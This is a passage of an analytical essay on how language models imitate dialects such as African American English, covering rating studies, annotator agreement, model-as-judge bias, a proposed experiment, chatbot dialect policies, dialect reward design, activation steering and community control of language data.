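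The remaining explanation is that some AAE speakers have absorbed the belief that standard English sounds more competent. One participant wrote that the AAE agent "sounds like they don't know how to speak proper English". The researchers tagged only eight comments this way, but the belief may also explain some of the 78 comments that called the standard agent easier to understand. Participants had to be confident that they understood AAE, and "Fa sho, I feel like it's" is not hard to understand. The researchers also used that tag for comments that the agent seemed more educated, so it doesn't separate clarity from status.

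If listeners believe that AAE is improper, the results for speech suggest that this belief is fairly specific. Listeners preferred the African American voice to the Standard American one when both read the same words, which would be unlikely if they had a general bias against Black-sounding speech. They may think less of AAE grammar in particular, or they may be used to software that writes standard English. Finch and colleagues suggest that preferences could change as people get used to chatbots that write in other ways. Exposure would weaken a preference based on habit, but it might not change a belief that AAE is improper, and a chatbot that exaggerates the dialect could strengthen that belief.

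## What this evidence can and cannot show

Most of the research measures things such as how often a model writes "ain't" or what a speaker of African American English (AAE) thinks of a sentence in a survey. It does not measure whether a chatbot's exaggerated AAE makes readers think less of AAE speakers. Each finding can therefore support only part of the case for harm.

### Which evidence supports which claim

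The case for harm depends on four claims: that models' imitations of a dialect differ from real use in consistent ways, that readers take these imitations as how the group talks, that the imitations give a false, demeaning or oversimplified picture of the group, and that this picture is itself a harm or causes one.

| Evidence | Departs from real use | Readers take it as real | Conveys something false or demeaning | Is or causes a harm |
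|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature counts | Strong | None | Weak | None |
| Audits of training text | Indirect, as an explanation | None | Indirect | None |
| Speakers' ratings | Good | Speakers only | Good, as speakers see it | Offence only |
| Speakers' comments | Examples | Examples | Examples | Examples of offence |
| Experiments on behaviour | None | Weak | Weak | Some, for the people using the chatbot |
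| Theory of human mockery | None | None | A possible mechanism | A possible mechanism |

*How far each kind of evidence can support each claim.*

Even feature counts depend on which features a program looks for. When Painter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, the method that scored highest with the program used for the training reward produced only 0.87 dialect markers per 1,000 tokens by a separate program's count, down from 2.34 before the reward training. A small difference in feature counts may therefore mean little, but the choice of program can't easily explain a gap as large as the one Dunlap and McCoy found between how often speakers and GPT-4o-mini used "ain't" in interviews.

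The evidence is weakest on whether outsiders mistake an imitation for the real dialect. The members of the public who checked phrases for Basoah and colleagues' video experiment accepted a misused "be" as AAE. But they chose from a list of dialects, so they may only have meant that AAE was the closest option.

### Do speakers agree with one another?

The three AAE speakers who judged web pages for *Data Caricatures* had 50 texts in common, so the researchers could check how far they agreed. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

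$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two people gave the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each had assigned their yeses and noes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators each call 25 of 100 texts stereotyped. By chance, they would both say yes to about 6 texts and both say no to about 56, so they would agree on 62.5%. If they actually agreed on 85%, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.6.

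| Question | Kappa on the four-point scale | Kappa with answers reduced to yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain AAE features? | 0.357 | 0.747 |
| Did a human write it? | 0.226 | 0.581 |
| Did a native speaker write it? | 0.095 | 0.619 |
| Is it appropriate for a model to generate? | 0.101 | 0.188 |
| Does it reinforce stereotypes? | 0.009 | -0.021 |

*Average agreement between pairs of annotators, from Data Caricatures.*

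With yes-or-no answers, the annotators mostly agreed on whether a native speaker had written a text. They hardly agreed on whether a model should generate it, and on stereotypes they agreed no more than chance would predict. The low agreement on the four-point scale suggests that they often agreed on the direction of an answer but not its strength.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is rare. If two people each flag 5 of 100 texts and never flag the same one, they agree on 90% of the texts but get a kappa of about -0.05. Painter and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, for this reason. But rarity probably doesn't explain the low kappa for stereotypes, because the annotators judged that about a quarter of the AAE texts in C4 reinforced them. The annotators also ranked the texts in very different orders, with a correlation of 0.083.

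The small number of texts is a bigger weakness. The annotators judged stereotyping only in texts they considered human-written AAE, which seems to have left about 14 shared texts for each pair. At the rates in the example, agreeing on one more of the 14 texts would raise a pair's kappa by about 0.19. That is nearly the whole difference between the results for appropriateness and stereotyping, so which of the two is higher means little. The 0.619 for native speakers probably comes from an equally small set of texts.

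The annotators may have disagreed because the question was flawed. The researchers deliberately did not define "stereotype" in detail, because they wanted the annotators' own views. One annotator may have been thinking of boasts about money, another of odd spellings and the third of insults. The reported 24.5% of texts that reinforce stereotypes would then combine answers to three different questions.

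The other explanation is that the annotators understood the question the same way but had different opinions about the answer. *Data Caricatures* takes roughly this view. It describes the low agreement as expected, because people have different attitudes to language, and treats it as a reason to involve more AAE speakers in developing models.

Researchers could test these explanations by asking the same annotators again a few weeks later and by giving them a clear definition. Annotators who repeat their answers have settled opinions, even if nobody else shares them, while those whose answers change at random were probably guessing. If the definition brought the annotators much closer to agreement, the original wording caused the disagreement. The study was not designed for either check, so both explanations remain possible.

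Under either explanation, three other AAE speakers could easily have produced a figure far from 24.5%. But disagreement among speakers doesn't show that the texts are harmless. If speakers sincerely disagree, it makes more sense to ask how many of them find a text stereotyped than to ask whether the text is stereotyped.

Speakers seem to agree more about the dialect itself than about whether a text is demeaning. For *DialectLLM*, three people from each of five countries judged whether particular grammatical features exist in their country's English, and all three gave the same answer 82.1% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance agreement, so it can't be compared directly with a kappa. But it is consistent with *Data Caricatures*, where speakers could agree that a sentence contained AAE but disagree about whether it demeaned anyone.

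### A harmless average can hide strong objections

If two groups of 100 people rate how mocking a text sounds, from -2 (strongly disagree that it sounds mocking) to 2 (strongly agree), their ratings could be very different and still have the same average.

| Rating | Divided group | Mild group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (strongly agree) | 15 people | 0 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0 | 45 people |
| -1 (disagree) | 85 people | 55 people |
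| Average | -0.55 | -0.55 |

*Invented ratings of a text for mockery.*

In the divided group, the 15 objectors contribute 30 points and the other 85 people contribute -85, so the average rating is -0.55. That average looks harmless, but those 15 people feel strongly that the text is mocking, while nobody in the mild group thinks it is.

An average below zero doesn't prove that most people disagreed. If 60 people agreed (+1) that a text was mocking and 40 strongly disagreed (−2), the average would be −0.2. Sandoval and colleagues cite averages below zero and say that the ratings of models' AAE were mostly on the side of disagreement. They are probably right, but only the full spread of ratings could confirm it.

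For offence, the number of strong objections matters more than the average reaction. Some people's indifference lowers the average, but it doesn't make up for another person's humiliation. The average is more useful for measuring a change in public opinion, where small shifts in many people can add up and opposite shifts cancel out.

Counting strong objections also has problems. In a sample of 100, a result of 15% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Some people may also object to real dialect when they see it in a survey. If 12 of 100 people strongly agreed that a real speaker's text was mocking, the 15 who objected to the model's text would be only 3 more than objected to real speech.

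A 15% objection rate could mean that everyone objects to the same 15% of texts, or that 15% of people object to every text. In the first case, a developer could look for what those texts have in common and fix it. In the second, better grammar may not help, because those people may not want a chatbot to use their dialect at all. To tell these cases apart, researchers need several people to rate each text and each person to rate several texts.

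### Who does the rating

A small panel can easily miss a minority view. If 15% of speakers find a text mocking, there is a 72% chance that neither of two randomly chosen raters will, and a 61% chance that none of three will. A panel needs 19 raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one who finds the text mocking.

Painter and colleagues had only two raters per variety, and five of the six were men. Winkler and colleagues had 76 Bavarian speakers, enough to reveal a minority view, but they rated only ten answers. A study needs many raters to show well how much people differ, and many texts to show well how much a model's output varies.

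Online platforms make it cheaper to recruit more people, but they don't reach everyone, which is why many of the raters in the ChatGPT study by Fleisig and colleagues lived abroad. The researchers found them with filters on the survey site Prolific, which depend on what people say about themselves, so someone listed as a native speaker of Jamaican English may have left Kingston at the age of six.

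People who sign up for paid surveys about AI may also be less worried about it than other people in their communities. If so, the ratings understate speakers' objections. Nobody knows how large this effect is.

*DialectLLM* recruited Nigerian annotators from Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa backgrounds and told them to judge how people in their country use English, not how they use it themselves. Both steps reduce the risk of mistaking one person's habits for a nation's. Asking people to judge for their country works less well for questions about harm, because they can't easily report whether their compatriots would feel insulted.

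### What a rating measures

Sandoval and colleagues asked raters whether a text sounded like something a Black American might say. A high score on this question doesn't show that a text is good AAE, because Black Americans speak standard English too. The raters also felt that continuations of radio interviews in standard English could fit that description.

A Jamaican who gives a reply a high score for stereotyping is reporting how it strikes her, and perhaps predicting what others would conclude from it. Her rating doesn't measure whether anybody came to believe the stereotype. Ratings of offence are closer to measuring harm because they concern the rater's own feelings, but Sandoval and colleagues asked people to imagine the text coming from a chatbot. Someone who says a sentence would offend her might not mind it in practice, or might mind it more after the tenth time.

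People who test language models professionally have similar doubts about measures of representational harm. Two papers describe what appear to be the same 12 interviews, held in the summer of 2024 and mostly with staff at technology companies. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) reports that 11 of the 12 raised concerns about validity, and 11 said that public tests didn't fit their own product or setting. Nine thought that measuring representational harms required more and different information than measuring other harms, such as privacy violations.

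*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant who examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias and found that many of its sentences merely contained words about gender. The same person complained that after running a test "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem. That difficulty also applies to the finding that speakers of less prestigious varieties rated ChatGPT's replies as 25% more demeaning, because nobody has established how large an increase is serious.

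Harvey and colleagues recommend defining a concept before building a test for it. For stereotyping, that includes deciding whether flattering stereotypes count. They also recommend publishing a test's scores on well-known texts so that later users can compare their results. Sandoval and colleagues' ratings of real AAE provide such a comparison.

Some of the obstacles were commercial. A few participants said that their colleagues considered openly demeaning output too unlikely to be worth measuring. But bad dialect is rarely openly insulting, so those colleagues would miss most of it. Another participant, who speaks one of Europe's smaller languages, had thought about building a test for it but gave up because few people would use the test. Speakers of small dialects probably face the same problem.

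The interviews can't show how common these complaints are. The researchers wrote to 73 strangers who seemed suitable and interviewed one. Most participants were recruited in other ways, and people frustrated with existing tests may have been more eager to talk.

### Can a model replace the raters?

A language model used as the judge could score thousands of texts cheaply. This method works best when researchers compare whole systems. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) found that scores from automatic measures, including a small GPT-5 model, tracked human scores for translations into Egyptian Arabic. However, the human check covered only four systems, two chosen for high automatic scores and two with lower ones, and such a group is fairly easy to rank correctly.

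Al Kautsar and colleagues compared a model's scores with people's for four Arabic dialects, and the average difference was mostly less than one point. But the scores measured accuracy and fluency, not authenticity or offence. The differences were also larger for the weakest of the three translation systems, so the model's scores are least reliable on bad output and not much use for finding bad imitations.

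A model's judgment of a single text can be far off. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) tested models on Indian languages written in the Latin alphabet. A model gave one response 10.4 out of 12, while a native reader gave it 3. Over 72 responses, the scores differed by about 4 points on average. *Assessing Thai Dialect Performance in LLMs with Automatic Benchmarks and Human Evaluation* (2025) abandoned automatic judging because Gemini 2's fluency scores for Lanna, the dialect of northern Thailand, had a correlation of only 0.536 with those of native speakers. Gemini 2 had itself done well on the dialect tests, so a model that can use a dialect isn't necessarily a good judge of it.

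In a study of Indian languages summarised in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), models and people ranked systems broadly similarly but agreed less on individual answers. Kappa was 0.49 when they picked the better of two answers and 0.31 when they scored one answer at a time. Some of the other studies in the review did not compare model judgments with human ones.

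A language model used as a judge can also overrate obvious dialect. Painter and colleagues had the model Phi-4 choose between text from a model trained for one variety and text from a model trained on several. For Australian English, Phi-4 chose the single-variety model's text every time, while two Australians chose it in only 34% of the cases where they had a preference. The Australians rarely agreed with each other, so their choices aren't a firm standard either. Phi-4's choices also depended heavily on its instructions. In another comparison, giving it a list of Australian features raised its preference for the dialect-trained model's text from 43% to 81%.

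*DialectLLM* reports a scoring fault that made small models look better than they were. Its judges could decline to score a text that contained no relevant features, and they sometimes did so when a small model had failed completely, for instance by answering in Tagalog when asked for Philippine English. The average then excluded those failures.

Bias against the dialect itself may be the most serious problem for questions about harm. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models 35 short texts in both standard English and AAE and asked yes-or-no questions about them. On average, the models called the AAE versions professional in tone 77 percentage points less often. All 19 models found more anger in the AAE versions, and 18 found more toxicity, although the content was the same.

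A model with this bias could score an accurate AAE text as more offensive than a poor imitation that contained less AAE. Törnberg's experiment makes it hard to trust a model's judgment of whether AAE is demeaning, and switching to another model probably wouldn't help. But Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying a list of features, so they may use those features more often than real AAE does. Also, no people answered the same questions, so the experiment doesn't show that models judge AAE more harshly than people do.

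### The missing experiment

None of the rating or user studies tested whether reading a model's version of a dialect changes what outsiders think of the dialect's speakers. Much of the argument depends on this effect, and an ordinary randomised experiment could test for it.

The researchers would ask AAE speakers to answer everyday requests, such as a complaint about a late parcel, in their own AAE and then in standard English. A model would answer the same requests in AAE. Some of its answers would contain errors of form, such as "I tall" or "wuz", while others would be grammatical but include an invented childhood in a tough neighbourhood. Keeping these two groups separate would show which kind of error matters. The researchers would then randomly assign people who don't speak AAE to read only one kind of answer.

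The most important comparison is between readers of the imitation and readers of real AAE. If a study compared readers of the imitation only with readers of standard English, any drop in their opinion of AAE speakers might come from existing prejudice against the dialect rather than from the model's mistakes.

Researchers should also vary what readers believe about the author. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), some people thought less of a text once they learned AI had helped to write it, and one said it now felt as if it "lacked a soul". That study wasn't about dialect, but readers might similarly dismiss a chatbot's AAE if they knew its source. To test this, researchers could show half of the readers a label saying that AI wrote the text and show the rest no label.

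Afterwards, the readers would judge whether AAE speakers would say certain sentences, some of them incorrect AAE. This would test whether they had taken the imitation as accurate. They would also estimate facts about AAE speakers, such as how many have a degree, and choose between applicants for a flat after hearing recorded messages, some in AAE. A follow-up a month later would show whether any change lasted.

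| Result, compared with readers of standard English | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Opinions fall after the imitation but not after real AAE | The model's errors cause the harm |
| Opinions fall equally after both | Readers react to the dialect, however accurate it is |
| Opinions fall only when the imitation has no label | A label could prevent the harm |
| Opinions don't fall after either | A few texts have little effect, though years of them might |

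*Possible results of the experiment.*

The experiment would have to be large, because a few short texts are unlikely to change anyone's mind much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, half of what researchers usually call small, it would need about 1,570 readers in each group. If a study with 50 readers per group found no difference, that would be almost no evidence against an effect this small.

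AAE speakers should also read the texts, but researchers should ask them different questions, about stress and whether they feel they belong. Even a large study that found no change in either group wouldn't persuade someone who thinks a demeaning depiction is harmful in itself that the texts are harmless.

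## What a model should do when dialect is wanted

Developers have to decide how a chatbot should answer messages written in Singlish or African American English (AAE), although no one yet knows how a bad imitation affects readers' opinions. The four main policies are to always answer in the standard variety, to refuse to imitate dialects, to mirror the user's variety, and to write in a dialect only when asked.

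### Four policies and three users

| Policy | AAE speaker writes in AAE and asks for nothing special | AAE speaker writes in AAE and asks for a reply in it | Outsider writes in standard English and asks for AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always standard | Standard | Standard | Standard |
| Refuse to imitate | Standard | Refusal | Refusal |
| Mirror the user | AAE | AAE | Standard |
| Only on request | Standard | AAE | AAE |

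*What three users get if the model follows each policy strictly.*

A model that always answers in the standard variety serves people who just want a plain answer, including most of the AAE speakers who chose between two agents in Basoah and colleagues' video experiment. It also never produces clumsy dialect. But it doesn't serve speakers who want the model to write as they do.

Smith and colleagues suspect the policy has wider effects. They point to American schools, where many teachers see standard English as a way to unite a class. Black students who speak AAE feel compelled to adopt standard English, which affects their schoolwork and how they see themselves. A chatbot that writes only standard English might add to that pressure, especially since people tend to trust automated systems too much. The comparison is loose, because a chatbot doesn't grade its users or correct them in front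 of their friends.

The policy is harder to defend when a model finishes or edits someone's own writing. A person who asks in AAE about train times and gets an answer in standard English has still asked the question in their own words. But if an autocomplete tool turns "I ain't going" into "I'm not going" in a text message, the friend who receives it reads words the sender wouldn't have chosen.

Refusing to imitate dialects protects speakers from caricature. It also makes appropriation and impersonation a little harder, though an outsider can always find a model that doesn't refuse. But it denies help to a Jamaican writing a wedding speech in patois and to a novelist whose characters come from Glasgow. A refusal can also be insulting, because a model that will write like a London barrister but not like a Jamaican grandmother treats her speech as something close to offensive content.

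Both of these policies can contribute to erasure. Smith and colleagues point out that if a model produces only standard varieties, speakers who want replies in their own variety can't use it as fully as speakers of the standard can. The dialect also disappears from one more place where people read and write. How serious this is depends partly on how the model handles dialect input. Understanding a question in AAE and answering it in standard English doesn't deny that AAE exists, but calling the question ungrammatical, or rewriting it unasked, comes much closer to doing so.

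Mirroring lets dialect speakers get replies in their own variety without asking, as speakers of the standard already do. But some dialect speakers don't want this, and the model first has to recognise the dialect. *DialectLLM* tested how well 17 models could tell nine national varieties of English apart. The best models, mostly from 2025, were right about 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English in only 33% of cases and mistook it for American English in 31%. Using American spelling with a Canadian does little damage, but answering a white Texan in AAE because he wrote "y'all" and "ain't" would be more awkward.

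Even a fairly accurate detector can make many such mistakes when a dialect is rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 messages are in AAE, and a model recognises 18 of them but mistakes 5% of the other 980 for AAE. It will write 67 replies in AAE, and 49 of them, or 73%, will go to people who hadn't used it. The developer could make the model wait for stronger evidence before switching, but then more AAE speakers would get replies in standard English.

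Writing dialect only on request avoids most of these surprises and leaves the choice to the user. But the model still defaults to the standard variety, so dialect speakers have to ask for what other people get automatically, and they can ask only if they know it's possible. Outsiders can also request dialect as easily as speakers can, including people who want to pass as Black online.

### There is no correct answer, but there has to be a default

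Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behaviour is correct for a general-purpose chatbot. Defaulting to the standard variety reinforces its higher status, while mirroring other varieties risks stereotyping and appropriation. The choice is difficult partly because a model has no social identity of its own, and so no natural way of speaking. It could reflect the background of its developers or aim for a neutral voice, if such a thing exists. Smith and colleagues therefore think the more important question is who has the authority to decide, and at present a small number of companies do.

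A developer could fairly object that this doesn't help with next week's release. Every model has some default, and a team that puts off choosing one will get whatever its training produces. In Kou and colleagues' October 2026 tests, for example, public chatbots answered AAE almost entirely in standard English but answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin. That difference seems unlikely to reflect a deliberate policy.

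Every policy harms someone, but not necessarily equally, and some mistakes are easier to correct than others. A user who wanted AAE and got standard English can ask again, but asking again doesn't undo the harm to a user who feels mocked by imitated AAE. This favours having chatbots answer in standard English by default and use dialect on request. Autocomplete is different because the unwanted change is from the user's own wording to standard English, which favours something closer to mirroring.

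### What Black Americans said they wanted

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans who were familiar with AAE what they would want from a language model in seven scenarios. These included an assistant for work, an assistant for personal tasks, a customer service bot that had greeted them in AAE, autocomplete for emails and for text messages, and an on-screen tutor. For each one, the participants chose among five answers:

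- The model should always use standard English.
- It should always use AAE.
- It should detect how the user writes and adapt.
- It should let the user switch between the two.
- It doesn't matter, as long as the system works.

The most popular answers were standard English and a switch the user controls. People leaned towards standard English for formal tasks, including email, and were more open to AAE in casual ones. Automatic detection was more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere. That makes sense because the user has already started the message an autocomplete tool adds to, which shows how they want to sound.

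Sandoval and colleagues take the survey as clear evidence that Black Americans want AAE from language models in some settings. But people who would never turn on AAE may still want the option to exist for others, so the answers show demand for a choice more than demand for AAE. The participants were also between 25 and 64, which leaves out teenagers and most students, who may have different ideas about what belongs in a text message.

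The survey covered what participants wanted when they used a model themselves, but not whether they minded outsiders using the same switch. Use by outsiders is the main objection to providing dialect on request. A developer could try to limit the switch to members of the community, but would then have to ask users to prove their race or background, which would probably offend more people than it protected.

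### What OpenAI's rules say about style

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". When OpenAI announced the February 2025 version, it described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and said the document explains how to adapt it. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines, including the default style.

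Of the four policies, this is closest to writing dialect on request, since the company sets the default and the user can change it. But a general permission to change the style doesn't settle two hard cases. A model trying to be warm might reasonably match a user's Singlish without being asked, and a user who asks for a "funny Jamaican accent" is also changing the style. A rule for dialect would have to cover both cases and explain how to tell a faithful version from a caricature.

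### Which features should a model write?

Giving a model a list of a dialect's features can make its imitation more faithful. Many researchers take their lists from eWAVE, an online atlas where linguists have recorded 235 grammatical features across 77 varieties of English. But eWAVE records which features exist, and a model that treats the list as instructions can produce English that nobody speaks.

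*DialectLLM* gives an example from an earlier method, Trans-EnV, which had a model apply eWAVE's rules. In the supposedly Irish version of a request about organising a linen closet, the closet was "like, such a mess right now more good", and the next sentence began "Thou have any tips". Irish annotators flagged "thou" as archaic. The method also missed the most obviously Irish change, calling the closet a "hot press".

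The researchers, from the South Korean university KAIST and from Amazon, built their own method in five steps:

1. They collected possible differences from Standard American English. The grammar came from eWAVE. No similar catalogue covers words and spelling, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 searched the web for differences such as "parking lot" and "car park", and another model filtered the results.
2. Native speakers, most of them linguists where the researchers could find them, rated how common each feature is in their variety. They also marked whether a model should use it.
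3. Models wrote conversations in Standard American English around words that vary between countries. Some requests contained such a word, while others were meant to draw it out of the reply.
4. Models converted the conversations into each variety. They handled words and spelling well, but kept slipping back into standard grammar, so the researchers had them apply the grammatical rules one at a time.
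5. Native linguists read samples, and the researchers corrected the rules that had gone wrong.

The second step is the most important for avoiding caricature, because it separates what a model should understand from what it should write. For example, every annotator said that people in their country commonly use "like" as a filler, as in "I am, like, really tired", but that a model shouldn't. Depending on the variety, they excluded up to 90% of the eWAVE features from a model's replies. The researchers then made two versions of the conversations, one with the features that users might write and one with only those that suited a model. Speakers preferred the replies with fewer features in about 81% of pairs and those with more in 4%, though the instructions they were given may have encouraged this.

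The last step caught errors that are easy to miss. An example written for Trans-EnV changed "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum". The rule was about the verb's tense, but the example also dropped "yesterday", so a model following it learned to delete expressions of time. Models also used "organise" in Canadian English, where the spelling is "organize", and "aubergine" in Australian English, where the word is "eggplant".

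Native speakers preferred the new method to Trans-EnV in nearly 99% of comparisons. That is a big improvement, but Trans-EnV is a weak baseline that uses "thou" in Irish English. The study also didn't compare the new method's output with text by real speakers, so it doesn't show that the dialect is authentic.

The frequencies are also rules of thumb, not counts of real speech. Annotators rated each feature from 1 to 4, which set its chance of being selected for a conversation at 0%, 30%, 60% or 100%. Replacing "call" with "ring" in British English got a 3, or 60%, because Britons say both. The method selects each feature separately, so a conversation with room for 20 features rated 3 would get about 12 of them on average, whether or not any speaker would combine them.

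It can be hard to separate the dialect features a model should write from those it should only understand. *DialectLLM* gives its own Irish version of the linen closet request as an example of the restrained set, and that version contains "What tips ye have". Yet speakers who compared replies found some features, including "ye", too informal for a model.

So much restraint may itself be a form of erasure. Removing 90% of a dialect's recorded grammar leaves something close to standard English with local words and spelling. That may suit an Irish or Australian user, who still gets "hot press" or "arvo" (afternoon). The approach might work badly for AAE, which wasn't one of the nine varieties. AAE uses American spelling and much of what makes it distinctive is its grammar, so a model that avoided the grammar would be left mainly with slang. Basoah and colleagues' AAE agent used slang and not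 much else, and some of its users thought it sounded like a joke.

The annotators may have absorbed the belief that proper writing is standard writing, but it would be odd to overrule a community's own speakers in order to respect their dialect. More importantly, they were judging an assistant's replies, and a model helping a playwright with a scene in a Dublin pub needs many of the features they excluded.

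### Rewarding a model for dialect

Painter and colleagues are more concerned about the gap between what a model understands and what it writes. Current models can follow a complaint in Indian English that asks a company to "do the needful" and "prepone" (bring forward) a delivery, but they answer in American-leaning standard English. Painter and colleagues argue that every speaker should have the option of a reply in their own variety, not that everyone needs one. This is compatible with *DialectLLM*, which deliberately leaves part of the gap open but still supports having models write in other national varieties.

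Painter and colleagues found that tests of understanding can miss changes in what a model writes. They trained a Northern British version of Qwen3-8B and then adjusted it with three methods. Its score for recognising the sentiment of British text was 87.9% before the adjustments and 88.0% after each of them. But the adjustments visibly changed what the models wrote, and the method that optimised most strongly for a reward based on dialect features left the fewest recognisable dialect markers.

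It seems strange that the strongest push for dialect features would leave the fewest markers. The formula for the reward suggests one way this could happen. A program gave each dialect feature a probability $p_i$ of being present in an answer, and the dialect part of the reward was

$$D = \log\left(1 + \sum_i p_i\right)$$

This made up 80% of the reward, and the rest depended on whether the answer kept the meaning of a reference answer. If the program is certain that an answer contains three features and no others, the sum is 3 and $D$ is log 4, or about 1.39. If it gives each of 20 features a probability of only 0.2, the sum is 4 and $D$ is about 1.61. A text with weak signs of many features can therefore get a higher reward than one with three unmistakable features. Painter and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the mismatch they found between the reward and recognisable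 dialect.

The formula also has no penalty for exaggeration. Each additional certain feature raises the score, although going from 10 to 11 raises it less than going from 2 to 3. The dialect part doesn't check whether a speaker would use the feature in that place, either. A better reward might compare how often features appear in an answer with their rates in real speech, and lower the score when they appear too often or too rarely, though the developer would need enough real speech to measure those rates.

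The training answers had a related weakness, because a program had converted them into dialect using rules based on eWAVE, the same catalogue that led to "thou". One of the three methods also trained the model on pairs of answers in which the dialect version was always treated as better than the standard one. This teaches a model to prefer dialect, but not to detect when a user wants it. To offer users a choice, a developer would have to train the model on requests for both dialect and standard English, or keep a separate dialect model and switch to it when needed.

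### Keeping a writer's own AAE

Autocomplete should continue in the writer's dialect, because the model is finishing someone else's sentence. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested whether models do this, using tweets by AAE speakers, each split into a beginning and an ending. The models chose between the original ending and a standard English version. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

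This evidence is a little weaker than the title suggests. The models chose between endings rather than correcting anyone's text, and they didn't all behave alike. After an AAE beginning, Phi-4 chose the standard ending 59.9% of the time, but Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63.4% of the time. The standard endings were also tidier, because another model had written them. One original was "When Im On Hold For less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp", and a model that rejects this may be avoiding the irregular spelling and capitalization as much as the dialect. However, the probabilities that the models assigned favored standard endings most strongly for tweets with multiple negation, such as "ain't nobody", which suggests that grammar matters too.

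The researchers then changed the models' behaviour without retraining them. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents that text as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers for 7,000 tweets in AAE and in standard English, and the average difference gave them a direction from standard English towards AAE. They chose the four layers that seemed to have the most influence on the preference and, while the model was running, pushed each of them in that direction:

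$$h' = h + \beta w v$$

Here $h$ is the layer's original list of numbers, $v$ is the direction, $w$ is larger for layers with more influence, and $\beta$ sets the overall strength, so nothing changes when $\beta$ is 0.

With this method, known as activation steering, the models chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Putting examples in the prompt raised the rate by only 5 to 10 points. After a standard beginning, the steered models still chose the standard ending about as often as before. But steering too strongly can impose AAE on people who aren't writing in it. With the steering strength $\beta$ set to 1, Phi-4's choice of standard endings after standard beginnings fell from 89% to 68%, so the researchers used a lower strength for that model.

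They also checked directly for caricature, which most attempts to improve dialect output don't do. Three AAE speakers read 200 AAE openings, each with an ordinary continuation and a steered one in random order, and marked any continuation whose AAE sounded "exaggerated, forced, or like a stereotype". The instructions gave examples such as piling up features as no real speaker would, using features incorrectly, and reading like mockery. The raters marked about a third of the ordinary continuations and one in 20 of the steered ones.

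The researchers conclude that steering doesn't make a model overuse AAE. That is probably right, but their question to raters combined too much dialect, wrong dialect and mockery, so a mark doesn't show which fault a rater had in mind. A rater might have marked an unsteered continuation for a single misused "be", even if it contained very little AAE. Separate boxes for each fault would have shown developers what to fix. The raters had also just chosen which continuation better kept the writer's style, and they picked the steered one far more often. That choice may have made them readier to find fault with the unsteered one.

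The results apply to continuing a speaker's own post. A chatbot's reply is different because the user may not want it to sound like them. The researchers recommend consulting the affected communities and paying attention to users' consent before anyone deploys the method. They warn that using it in the opposite direction could worsen the bias against AAE.

### Who gets to decide?

These methods leave the main decisions with whoever builds the model. The annotators for *DialectLLM* decided which features suited a reply, but not whether to build the system or who could use it. The three AAE speakers who judged the steered text had more say because they were on the research team.

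Smith and colleagues want speech communities to have more control. They recommend that developers test for harm to speakers of different varieties, as they do for race and gender, and publish the results. They also want funders to help communities build their own datasets and models. They want large companies to pay and credit the people whose language they use, and to share decisions about data, training and release with them. Some communities might decide not to share their language at all, and Smith and colleagues think funders should support that choice too.

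Communities and companies have already tried parts of this, mostly with whole languages rather than dialects. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori-owned non-profit in New Zealand, ran a competition in which speakers recorded more than 300 hours of Māori. The non-profit used the recordings to build speech recognition and pronunciation tools, and set its own rules for protecting the data. Masakhane, a network of more than a thousand people in 30 African countries, has worked on translation for about 40 African languages. Smith and colleagues also cite AI4Bharat, a university laboratory that makes open tools for Indian languages. Because it is a university laboratory, it is less clear how much control ordinary speakers have.

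In another case, the government of Iceland worked with OpenAI because it feared that English would increasingly replace Icelandic online. A local company, Miðeind, assembled 40 volunteers to train GPT-4 on Icelandic grammar and culture. They helped improve the model's Icelandic, but OpenAI kept control of the model, and Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how much Icelanders will share in the profits.

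These projects show that communities can collect data and build useful tools. Smith and colleagues don't report how speakers rated the results, so the projects don't show that community control makes imitations less demeaning. A fair test would have the same speakers rate text from a community's model and a company's model without knowing which was which.

Zaghouani offers more detailed rules for people who use language models to build dialect collections. He proposes that communities help set the scope of a project, the labels, the conditions for release and the process for reviewing harm. Models should draft from real examples of the dialect, native speakers should check everything before release, and projects should record reviewers' disagreements, because these may reflect real variation. Communities that face political risk or discrimination could restrict access to their data. He hasn't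 tested the rules, but several are ordinary good practice and wouldn't be hard to try.

Deciding who can represent a dialect's speakers is difficult. Iceland has a government and Māori have established organisations, but AAE, with more than 30 million speakers by one estimate, has no body that could give or refuse permission on their behalf. Zaghouani suggests that researchers should use fieldwork to find representative speakers in communities without an advocacy group, but then the researchers choose the representatives. National projects have a similar problem, because a government that funds its own language models may promote the national standard and neglect the dialects.

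Community control can also conflict with individual choice. If representatives of AAE speakers decided that no company should offer the dialect, they would overrule people in Sandoval and colleagues' survey who wanted a switch for it. If they approved it, they would overrule the AAE speaker who was disturbed by the idea of a chatbot using AAE at all, though her objection would be easier to meet if the switch were off by default.
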